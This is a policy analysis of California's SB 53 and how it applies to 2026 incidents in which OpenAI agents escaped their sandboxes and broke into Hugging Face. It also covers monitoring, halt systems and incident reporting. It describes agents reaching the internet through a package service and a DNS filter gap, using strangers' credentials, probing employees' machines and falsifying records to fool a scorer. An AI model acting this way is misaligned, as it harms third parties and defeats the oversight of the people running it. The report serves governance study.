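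By then, however, it was less certain that California could enforce the Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 OpenAI had published another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under SB 53 and European law. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach and includes practices "that go beyond current legal requirements", while the newer document applies the relevant parts to specific regulatory duties. If only the newer document is OpenAI's framework under SB 53, breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework does not by itself violate the law. The Attorney General could reply that OpenAI presents the two documents as together describing its practices. The company's strictest rule, on halting development of a Critical model, comes from the Preparedness Framework.

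Anthropic separated its commitments in a similar way before SB 53 took effect. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy at the time contained detailed promises about what the company would do when a model reached certain abilities. For SB 53 it published a different document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Gallagher describes as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations. Gallagher writes for a group that campaigns for stricter rules, but SB 53 does give companies an incentive to promise less, because it punishes them for breaking their own promises.

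### Four cases

Suppose hackers working for a foreign government copy the weights of a large developer's unreleased model. The theft alone would not put the company in violation of SB 53's weight-security clause, even though the clause was written for this kind of case. The Attorney General would have to show that the company had failed to follow its published practices, or that what it published did not meet the law's requirements. The company might not have to report the theft to the state either, since a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident on its own only if it results in death or injury.

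On 9 October 2026, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (2026) reported that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng. An employee is an "internal party", but the clause protects weights, and a hidden recorder captures conversation. The clause would apply only if a recording revealed something, such as a password, that helped someone reach the weights, or if the case exposed a failure to follow insider controls that OpenAI's framework had promised. Otherwise the case is a matter for the criminal courts. It also doesn't concern containment, because no model was involved.

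In the same month, researchers at the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (2026) reported that the agents needed less than 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its programme for reporting security flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

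The Cathedral case differs from the Hugging Face one, even though AI agents did the breaking in, because these agents were working for the people who had sent them. For Anthropic, it was a failure of protection against outsiders. The weight-security clause covers external parties, but only where weights are at stake, so SB 53 probably does not apply. A company might reasonably worry that internal messages contain passwords or network details that could help someone reach the weights, and its framework could promise to keep business and research systems apart, but SB 53 does not require that promise. A duty to protect customers' contact details is more likely to be found in data breach laws.

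In July, OpenAI's models left their test environment and attacked someone else. Nothing OpenAI has reported suggests that anyone copied or altered the models' weights, so the one clause in SB 53 expressly about cybersecurity does not apply. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), in a multistate letter to OpenAI dated 4 August, complained that the company had "failed to confirm" that its test environment was isolated. No clause of SB 53 expressly requires a company to confirm this. If the law applies, it does so through the internal-use clause and the general requirement to describe mitigations, both of which depend on catastrophic risk.

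### Whether SB 53 already covers containment

SB 53 arguably already requires OpenAI to describe in its framework how it keeps a model contained during a test, and to do what the framework describes. The law defines catastrophic risk by what could foreseeably happen, so the test could qualify even though the Hugging Face break-in caused nothing like $1 billion in damage. The relevant risk is the one OpenAI took when it set up the test, and the company's own ratings are useful evidence of it, because the Preparedness Framework addresses harm far above the state's thresholds. If a company rates a model High or Critical for hacking and then switches off some of its safeguards for a test, it can hardly claim that a catastrophic cyberattack was unforeseeable.

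The argument is strongest for the most capable models, but it is not conclusive even for them, because the risk must be "material" as well as foreseeable. OpenAI might reply that a rating describes what a model could do if misused, whereas the chance that a model would cause a catastrophe during a hacking test was remote. The argument is of little use for ordinary escapes. The agent that attacked OpenAI's supporting service in May was trying to open some files for a spreadsheet. That episode alone hardly seems a catastrophic risk, yet it was the first sign of the behaviour that led to the July break-in.

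Minor failures also seem to be far more common than disastrous ones. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of these episodes may have harmed no one. But if the figure is even roughly right, a rule limited to catastrophic risk could exclude most of the failures a company might use to learn how its containment breaks.

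The complaint also suggests how the state sees its options. Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and announced the lawsuit in mid-November (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). He alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. This is effectively a containment case, but the complaint's title page lists only California's general statute on unfair competition and its public nuisance statute, not SB 53.

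This does not prove that Bonta's lawyers think SB 53 is useless. The unfair-competition statute lets the state sue over business practices that break other laws, so a violation of SB 53 could still form part of the case, and SB 53 expressly leaves other legal remedies in place. The older statutes also have practical advantages. Bonta is asking for an injunction and for abatement, an order to remove the danger, while SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. He can also challenge misleading safety assurances without first establishing which of OpenAI's documents is its framework. The state claims, for instance, that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while assuring people that its test environments were secure.

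SB 53 is better read as covering containment only when an escape could foreseeably end in catastrophe, and then only by holding a company to its own plan. On this reading, it imposes no containment duty below that level. If the law contained a plain duty to keep models inside their test environments, one would expect that duty to be prominent in the text.

### What OpenAI's request would add

OpenAI asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout the model lifecycle to keep models from "circumventing internal security controls". The existing weight-security clause covers only model weights and protects them against people. OpenAI's wording would also protect a company's security controls against its own models, whether or not any weights moved.

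The proposed wording also sets no threshold of harm. If legislators adopted it as written, the duty would cover an agent that broke into a supporting service to finish a spreadsheet, as well as one that could cause a billion dollars in damage. They might well restore the catastrophic threshold, since the rest of the framework depends on it, and the amendment would then mostly spell out what the internal-use clause arguably already requires. The phrase "throughout the model-development lifecycle" would still be useful, because it would settle whether a training run or a test counts as internal use.

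As published, OpenAI's request would not affect the conference-room case or Cathedral's intrusion. It would also do little about stolen weights, except where a model did the stealing or a control happened to hinder both thieves and models. The broader version in OpenAI's newsletter, which leaves out the purpose, could cover more, but OpenAI has not proposed any specific improvement in theft protection.

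The smallest amendment that would satisfy OpenAI's request is an eleventh topic for the framework, covering how the developer keeps its models from getting past its security controls at every stage of development. OpenAI did not ask for a minimum standard, so each company would still decide what to write. If such a clause had been in force in July, OpenAI's liability for breaking its framework would have depended on what it had promised. The unmonitored ExploitGym runs would clearly have breached a promise to monitor every evaluation for signs of escape, but they might have been lawful if OpenAI had promised to monitor only where it judged monitoring appropriate.

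## What security would mean at each stage of development

OpenAI asked California for stronger cybersecurity "throughout the model-development lifecycle" but did not say what a developer should do at any stage. The closest thing to a specification is the set of measures OpenAI has taken in its own laboratory since July, some of which it has tightened since August. It has described them in a series of posts, most broadly in *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026. OpenAI has not publicly proposed that California write these measures into law.

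The November statement divides a model's life into research (which includes training and testing), use by the company's staff, and release to customers. According to a Japanese report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI combines four protections. It trains the model to behave as intended (alignment), limits the files, tools and networks the model can reach, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors what the model does. During research it relies mainly on the limits and the monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. A model that can reach nothing is of little use, so OpenAI later has to loosen the limits and depend more on the model's behaviour.

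A single rule would not suit every stage of development. A ban on internet access is reasonable for a model in training, but it would severely limit many of the products OpenAI sells.

### Pretraining

A model in pretraining only predicts text. It has no tools and issues no commands, so it cannot get past a security control and needs almost no containment. The dangers come from people, who might copy the half-finished weights or slip material into the training data so that the finished model misbehaves in circumstances they choose. A company can reduce these risks by restricting who can read or change the weights, keeping a record of every copy, and checking the data for tampering.

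If legislators adopted OpenAI's stated purpose of stopping models from circumventing internal controls, the duty would require very little during pretraining, with two exceptions. First, companies may give a partly trained model some tools to see what it can do, and from then on they are running an evaluation. Second, they may use an older model to help build the new one. Lehane wrote in September that AI was already accelerating parts of the research behind OpenAI's next models. An agent that can edit the training code or open the new model's weights is a security risk even though the new model is not, so a rule that applied only to the model in training would not cover it.

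### Reinforcement learning

During reinforcement learning, the model starts taking actions, so it may find a way out of its sandbox. If it earns a reward for trying, the company has trained it into a habit that can persist through every later stage.

Before July, OpenAI's sandboxes depended heavily on the supporting service through which agents eventually escaped. According to the company's technical report, agents fetched software packages through this service instead of contacting public websites, as a security measure. But many jobs shared credentials for the service, so agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart could all write to the same place.

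On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. One then tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, but the agent got out through the package service instead.

In August, OpenAI set stricter requirements for this environment. It now requires stronger isolation for any job that runs model-written code and for software that a model's output could compromise. OpenAI also designed its network controls so that breaking into one job or supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced the number of accounts with permanent privileges. As a result, an agent should have to defeat several independent barriers.

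By late October the company had gone further and decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reported that it made this decision because of the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and internet infrastructure security.

Going offline also deals with the misuse of permitted internet access, which a stronger sandbox would not prevent. In a training run on 13 May, OpenAI had given an agent access to the internet. The agent needed a missing file and used somebody else's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for it.

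Companies test such barriers by attacking them, a practice known as red-teaming. OpenAI now has its strongest models do this continually. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, lists ways these models found to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes, and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. Agents had done all three in July. Nobody can tell from the test results how many holes remain. This kind of testing will also always be limited because the company tests the barriers with models it already has, then uses the barriers to hold a new model that may be better at breaking out.

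### Evaluation

Evaluations ran in much the same environment as training, but with some safeguards deliberately removed. The work can also be much larger than anything an ordinary customer would attempt. The November statement gives the example of 10,000 agents that OpenAI put to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluid flow. People cannot check each action in a run that large, so the company needs automatic monitoring.

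OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluation in which a model uses tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the August rule covered every use with tools. Simple detectors first inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though this varied widely between jobs.

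OpenAI's threshold for monitoring is based on a model's ability, whereas SB 53's threshold is based on the computing power used in training. Ability is more closely related to the danger, since a small, efficient model that hacks well would qualify. But outsiders would find it harder to check, and OpenAI itself decides which models are as capable as Sol. A model can also reach the threshold partway through training, before anyone has measured its ability. A law with an ability threshold would need to apply as soon as a developer had reason to expect a model to reach it, or the monitoring might start too late.

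The monitors work best on models that reveal what they are doing. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI checks how easy each model is to monitor, both during training and before release. A model that writes out its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that cheats without mentioning it. A law that only required monitoring would not guarantee that models revealed enough for the monitoring to be useful.

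Some evaluations happen outside the developer's premises. OpenAI has described a hacking test that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. While looking for a way into the simulated network it was meant to attack, Sol took two unapproved actions. In one, it used an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public, and registered accounts with outside providers. The institute said the unapproved actions may have happened because the agents had open internet access but had not been told explicitly what they could use it for.

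OpenAI's own sandboxes could not have prevented this, because the institute had set up the test. A duty covering evaluation would have to assign responsibility in such cases. Legislators could require developers to give a model only to testers who agree to certain protections, but that might make independent testing slower and less common.

### Use by the company's own staff

When employees start using a new model for real work, it leaves the isolated research environment. At OpenAI, it can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. This is arguably the most dangerous step before release, because the model can now affect the systems that will train its successors. The model might leak confidential information, damage those systems or weaken the controls on them.

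Strict isolation would defeat the purpose of this stage, so the main protection is a review beforehand. OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and replays past coding sessions to see how the model would have behaved. It applies the same filters against hacking and biological weapons that it uses for the public. Employees who use Codex must generally have the review mode on, and OpenAI monitors everything the model does. An internal safety group may check the decision to go ahead, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process, but OpenAI does not need approval from anyone outside.

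OpenAI has also published a test of the new monitoring it built before returning a model to staff use. It replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared and began exploring other machines without a good reason, including some that belonged to other employees, which it failed to get into. "Low severity" may fairly describe the damage, but the behaviour is uncomfortably similar to the probing that preceded the July break-in.

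### Release and retirement

Release brings many more users, some of whom will deliberately try to make the model do harm. OpenAI therefore adds outside testing for its most capable models, and afterwards investigates suspicious customers, sometimes across several accounts. It also watches for people who copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Most of these measures guard against misuse by people, which OpenAI's request to California does not mention. The measures that address the model's own conduct continue the earlier monitoring and include a review of alerts the model set off while employees were using it.

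Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor or stop the copies that other people run, so the decision whether to publish is the last useful security measure.

Somebody could steal a retired model's weights from storage, or the company could run the model again. OpenAI's three stages do not include retirement, though the company has already had to set aside two models. After the July intrusion, it quarantined the weights of the research model that had done most of the hacking, and in September it decided not to resume training another model that had reached the internet. A rule for this stage could require a company to restrict access to such weights and to apply full containment if it ever ran them again. Deleting the weights would be safer, but researchers could no longer use them to find out why the model had misbehaved.

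### How quickly a company can stop a run

On 27 June, OpenAI's responders decided to let the run continue after an alert. Under the August rules, a likely breach of a critical security boundary brings in the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The important change is that when people are unsure whether a run is safe, it should now stop by default instead of continuing as it did in June.

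Hugging Face's count of the agents' actions in July works out to nearly five a minute. At that average rate, agents could still take about 150 more actions in the 30 minutes responders have to decide. OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes for the monitoring system to issue the alert, so the total could be around 300.

OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping research jobs, which it describes in *Control Room*. A job needs the system's permission each time it requests more output from the model. Once a person or an automatic monitor orders a halt, the system denies permission. The halt can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the computers briefly store earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that requests also fail by default if the system breaks down or if somebody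 turns it off or tampers with it. The system covers all of OpenAI's research on frontier models. Released products have separate procedures for taking a model offline.

At July's average rate, 35 seconds is enough for about three actions. But that time is measured from the order to halt, so it doesn't include how long the company takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. Stopping a model also does not undo what it has already done. By early July, agents had installed software in OpenAI's package service that let them keep running commands there. Software like that could remain after the model was stopped, so staff would still have to find and remove it.

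### The two pauses in training

The new controls have considerably delayed OpenAI's research. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it paused every job in its research clusters that ran frontier models and could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the jobs one at a time. On 18 August it also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many jobs involving Astra. OpenAI called the cost and delay to its research great but gave no dollar figure. It stressed in its newsletter that it had not paused all research or all training, and had not paused any product that customers used.

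The second pause came a month later. On 20 September, an agent training on a search task found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into network addresses, and used the gap to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

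OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and also stopped running them with tools. It then blocked the route in two independent places and said it would train a replacement model from scratch, with more work on alignment.

The agent asked a chatbot for help, and there is no sign that it broke into anyone's systems. But the new controls had mixed results in this episode. Monitoring was much faster than before. In July, eleven days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to discover what they had done. In September, the monitors took 15 minutes.

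Containment had not improved as much. OpenAI had said in August that it was building its network so that no single failure would let a model out, but a gap in one filter was enough. The company had said this work had only begun, so the gap may have been in an unfinished part. OpenAI did worst at stopping the run. If the alert was of the most serious kind, as a connection out of a restricted environment surely should be, the responders missed the 30-minute deadline by about two hours. At the rate agents attacked Hugging Face, they could take more than 700 actions in two and a half hours.

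The 35-second system that OpenAI described in November appears well suited to this failure, since it controls the model's output directly and does not rely on each researcher's program having a working stop function. But OpenAI also had an automatic shutdown in September, so on 20 September it would have met a legal duty that only required having one. To be effective, the duty would also need to require the company to test the system regularly under realistic conditions and show a regulator the results.

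### The security measures in the EU's code of practice

The European Union already attaches security duties to the whole life of a model, as OpenAI proposes that California do. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. Nolan notes that the Act also makes a policy like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mandatory. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. OpenAI has signed the code, which is voluntary.

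The code's security commitment lasts until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so it covers retired models, which OpenAI's three stages leave out. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with its main pretraining run. This avoids the difficulty in SB 53, where a model may not count as a frontier model until it has passed the computing threshold. The European threshold is also lower, at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. However, the code's security commitment exempts models less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

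A company that signs the code must set a security goal naming the kinds of attacker it intends to withstand. These must include outsiders who do not work for a government, as well as insiders. Under the code, the company should keep a register of where it stores the model weights, encrypt them, and limit which people and programs can use them. It should also run background checks on people with access, have independent experts review its security, and attack its own systems to find weaknesses. It can substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives, and phase measures in as a model becomes more capable.

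The code treats the model itself as a threat. Its measures against insiders also cover models that might copy their own weights out of the developer's systems or sabotage them, and it calls for sandboxes to prevent this. SB 53's clause on weights, by contrast, leaves it unclear whether a model can be an "internal party." But the European measure is still mainly about protecting the weights, so the security commitment does not fit well when a model breaks into another company without moving its weights.

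Another part of the code comes closer, requiring companies to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of a model and to apply safety measures throughout its life. The examples include defenses against a model that undermines its other safeguards. This could cover an agent that attacks its own test environment, though companies must work out for themselves which controls the risk calls for.

The code might well have failed to prevent the July intrusion. OpenAI was already using sandboxes, so it could have claimed to have the measure the code names. The testing the code requires might have exposed the weakness in the package service, but only if the testers had been as inventive as the agents. The code has no equivalent of OpenAI's rule that monitoring must cover every evaluation with tools, or of the 30-minute deadline. California could borrow the code's account of the lifecycle and its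 treatment of models as possible insiders, but it would still need to add provisions on monitoring and stopping runs.

### Three ways to write the duty

OpenAI's sentence could lead to very different laws. The following clauses are illustrations only, and neither OpenAI nor any legislator has proposed them.

- **Publish your practices (illustration).** A large frontier developer shall describe in its framework how it prevents its models from circumventing its security controls at every stage of development, and shall comply with that description.
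- **Meet a named standard (illustration).** A large frontier developer shall train, evaluate and internally use its models only in environments that meet the containment standard adopted by the Department of Technology.
- **Achieve a stated result (illustration).** A large frontier developer shall ensure that no model gains access, during development, to a system that the developer has not authorised it to use.

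OpenAI might well have complied with the publication clause throughout July. An honest description written in June would have mentioned separate environments for each run, an internal service for software packages, and internet rules that varied with the task. The July tests followed that design. The agents got out through flaws nobody at the company knew about, which would not have made the description false. OpenAI would have breached the clause only if it had promised more, for example that its models could not reach the internet.

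Publication might also have helped by prompting an outside reader to ask why OpenAI monitored much of its training but not its hacking tests. That would have worked only if the company had not redacted the relevant passage as a security secret.

The clause on standards needs to refer to a specific standard, but California has no containment standard for AI models to name. Familiar standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 cover how an organisation manages information security in general, so certification would not show that a sandbox could contain a capable agent. OpenAI's August rules can be used in place of a containment standard.

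Under those rules, the company would have been in breach as soon as it started the ExploitGym runs without monitoring, before any agent had misbehaved. The package service would also have failed to meet them, because compromising it was enough to reach the internet. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. If responders had treated it as one of the most serious kind, they would have had to pause the run. They could hardly have called it a false alarm, because they had already traced the activity to agents using the service to reach other parts of the network.

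This result is impressive, but OpenAI wrote the August rules after studying what had gone wrong in July. If California had adopted a standard in the spring of 2026, it would probably have reflected good practice at the time, which might have meant a sandbox and an internal package service much like OpenAI's. Standards in this field also become outdated quickly. The August rules called for isolating higher-risk work from the internet, and about nine weeks later OpenAI was training all its most advanced models offline. A statute listing the August controls would already have been behind the company's own practice, so the clause would need an agency that could revise the standard often.

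The result clause is the simplest to apply to the July incidents. OpenAI would have broken it by 8 July, when agents got back onto the internet, and again on 11 July at Hugging Face and on 19 July in its own research cluster. Nobody would have to examine the company's policies or decide whether its sandbox was reasonable, and OpenAI could not use the fact that the software flaws were previously unknown as a defence. The clause would also cover the agent that used a stranger's credential on 13 May. An isolation standard would not cover that case, because OpenAI had allowed the agent onto the internet.

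Under the clause as worded, though, a question to a chatbot would be a violation, just like a break-in at another company. SB 53 already ties the size of a penalty to the severity of the violation, which would help. Finding evidence of violations would be a harder problem. Hugging Face could see that somebody had attacked it, but outsiders could not see the attack on OpenAI's cluster. A company that faced a fine for every escape would also have a reason not to look hard for escapes.

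A company could instead have to show beforehand that its containment is good enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to set out their safety measures in a structured document before continuing reinforcement learning on any frontier model. Ideally the document would be a safety case, an organised, evidence-based argument like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that AI developers cannot yet match the rigour of those industries. The passage does not say that California should impose the requirement.

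If such a rule had covered evaluations as well as training, it would have mattered most on 7 July. OpenAI had just found that agents had taken over its package service, and it was about to restart its hacking tests with a repaired version of the service. The rule would have required someone to justify the restart by writing down how the agents had got in, what they had been using the service for, and why they could not do it again. The leaders of the response did not yet understand the messages between agents, and trying to write this justification might have revealed that. OpenAI restarted the tests that day, and the agents were back on the internet early the next morning.

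## Which incidents developers would have to watch for and report

A developer can breach a containment duty without anyone outside the company noticing. California could enforce a security requirement only if it learned of such breaches, so much of the requirement's value would depend on which incidents developers had to report. The definition of an incident would also affect the security work, because OpenAI wants the law to require monitoring "for potential serious incidents", and engineers have to know what a monitor should look for before they can build it.

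### The definitions side by side

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the law, gives them in full. OpenAI has since proposed two definitions of its own, one for monitoring and one for notifying victims. The first is in its August post, which Engadget quotes, and Lehane published the second in September. In the table, an italic *and* joins conditions that must both hold.

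| Definition | What has to happen | Harm threshold | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: model weights | Someone accesses, modifies or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorisation, *and* death or injury results | One death or bodily injury | The state |
| SB 53: catastrophe | Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | The state |
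| SB 53: loss of control | The developer loses control of a frontier model, *and* this causes death or injury | One death or bodily injury | The state |
| SB 53: deception | A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, *and* in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No actual harm, but a material increase in risk | The state |
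| OpenAI, August | The conduct of a frontier model in training or evaluation could bypass a third party's security controls *and* compromise its confidential information | None | Nobody (the duty is to monitor) |
| OpenAI, September | During development or evaluation, a model circumvents another organisation's security controls without authorisation *and* materially accesses, alters or destroys its protected systems or confidential information | No injury or dollar figure, but the access or damage must be material | The affected organisation |

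Under SB 53, frontier developers of any size have 15 days to report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

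Members of the public can file reports too, so Hugging Face could have reported the July intrusion itself. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review anyone else's. SB 53 exempts developers' reports from the public records law. It does not require a developer to tell the victim, and the public gets only an anonymised annual summary, starting in January 2027.

OpenAI's September proposal calls for "prompt written notice" but doesn't specify a number of days. Lehane also wrote that the company supports federal reporting rules for "other serious AI incidents" and was still working out which incidents those rules should cover. Neither of OpenAI's definitions would require a report to California.

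### The Hugging Face intrusion under SB 53

Three of SB 53's incident categories clearly do not cover the intrusion. The category on model weights does not apply because the agents are not known to have accessed any weights and nobody was hurt. The damage was also far from catastrophic.

The incident also falls outside the loss-of-control category, but only because nobody was hurt. SB 53 does not define loss of control, and OpenAI has left itself room to argue about the term. John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, told legislators in August that it has technical and legal meanings. He said the factors include whether the model was directed towards its given objective and whether people could contain it, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). OpenAI might use the first factor to argue that agents trying to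 pass ExploitGym were doing roughly what it had asked, though that would be a strained description of agents that spent days inside another company's systems.

The deception category is harder to dismiss because it does not require actual harm. The best evidence for it is the agents' research into falsifying records to fool the automatic scorer. Mission Local, summarizing the report by Wijk and colleagues, goes further and writes that the agents faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a record is certainly a deceptive technique, and the scorer belonged to the developer, but a scorer that marks a test is arguably neither a control nor a form of monitoring. Taking over the package service did subvert OpenAI's controls, but the agents mostly exploited software flaws, which is not obviously deception. The statute covers techniques a model uses "to subvert" monitoring, so an unsuccessful attempt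 might count.

The exception for evaluations probably would not have helped OpenAI. It covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its ExploitGym runs to test whether models could exploit flaws in the software it gave them. The exception would cover a test of whether a model would tamper with its own logs, but it should not cover a hacking test in which the model happened to do so.

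SB 53's exception for evaluations applies only to the deception category, so if a model injured somebody during a hacking test, the developer would still have to report it. Press accounts have made the exception sound broader. KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running and covers only incidents that injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, a description that omits deception. Mission Local describes the reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation.

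The last condition is that the manner of the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents sustaining an attack on a company's live systems is decent evidence of increased risk, but the attack alone doesn't meet this condition, and falsifying a test result is a much less alarming form of deception than hiding an attack from the security team. There is a respectable argument that OpenAI should have reported under this category, but the argument that it did not have to is somewhat stronger.

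If the category did apply, the deadline would depend on what counts as discovery. OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, which would have made a report due by 4 August. But responders had found on 5 July that agents controlled the package service, and counting from then would have made the report due by 20 July. A company that does not monitor its models discovers incidents later, so its deadline also comes later. A reporting deadline alone does not make a company look for incidents, which is a good reason to put monitoring and reporting in the same law.

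### The August hearing

The Assembly's cybersecurity and privacy committees held a joint hearing on 10 August, with witnesses from OpenAI, Anthropic, the Office of Emergency Services and the security company Palo Alto Networks. Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at the Office of Emergency Services, said at the hearing that the hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

Snow spoke before most of the relevant evidence was public. OpenAI published its technical report 16 days later, and Wijk and colleagues published theirs in late August. Lindsay told the committees that the company's investigation was unfinished and declined to classify the incident legally. The evidence about falsified records is directly relevant to the deception category, so the office had reason to look again. A spokesperson instead defended the law's limits, telling Mission Local for a 9 September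 article that the purpose of SB 53 is not to have AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the privacy committee's chair, said the primary problem was doubt about whether any company was complying with SB 53. A second problem was that the law seemed to "leave gaping holes" in the information the state needs to manage a serious cyberattack that does less than a billion dollars in damage.

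Bauer-Kahan offered no evidence of a particular violation, and legislators would have trouble finding any. The office can pass incident reports to the Legislature but does not have to. If it has received none, that could mean no qualifying incident has happened, or a company decided for itself that an incident did not qualify. The annual summary will not show which explanation is right, since it will cover only incidents the office has reviewed.

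A single injury is enough to make an incident reportable under SB 53's loss-of-control category. Bauer-Kahan described that category as requiring a foreseeable risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, but those figures come from the definition of catastrophic risk. The criticism that the law leaves gaps still holds. If a model shut down a company's systems for a month, SB 53 would not require a report unless somebody was injured, the losses passed $1 billion or the model had deceived its own developer.

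Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats policy at Anthropic, asked whether the computing threshold for a frontier model should be lowered, because less capable models were also doing dangerous things. One of the models in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving non-frontier models but does not require it.

### The Attorney General's investigation

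After investigating the hack, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on Monday 16 November (Holtzclaw, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*). The state claims that a lack of safeguards led to the hack (LAist, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*), but it still has to prove this.

Because the suit relies on older, general statutes, Bonta does not have to show that the intrusion was a critical safety incident. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that a private group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under a different law, California's computer-access law, on 29 September, the day Bonta served the company with a subpoena. The group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and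 is not asking for damages. OpenAI acknowledges that the breach was serious but calls the group's suit "completely without merit".

Subpoenas and lawsuits can bring out far more than SB 53's short incident report would, but an investigator may never know to ask if a company keeps an incident quiet. Bonta served the subpoena 70 days after OpenAI had told the public what happened.

### How lawmakers narrowed the categories

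The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required developers to report many more incidents, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They would have had to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights, even if no one was hurt. They would also have had to report loss of control that caused any amount of "damage to rights in money or property", and deception of the developer whether or not it was shown to increase catastrophic risk.

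Lawmakers rewrote the bill on 5 September, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records its final passage eight days later. Theft of weights and loss of control became reportable only if they caused death or bodily injury. Deception still did not have to cause harm to be reportable, but it now had to meet a test of increased risk. Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk from damage caused by a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" to damage caused by a single incident. This could matter for AI agents, since a company might treat one campaign against ten victims as ten incidents and so stay below the threshold. However, lawmakers broadened the definition in another respect by cutting the casualty threshold from 100 to 50.

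Under the July text, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion. The agents were out of OpenAI's control, and they altered a private repository and left Hugging Face with 41 servers to investigate. It would be hard to argue that this did no damage to property rights. The case for reporting the incident as deception would also have been stronger without the risk test.

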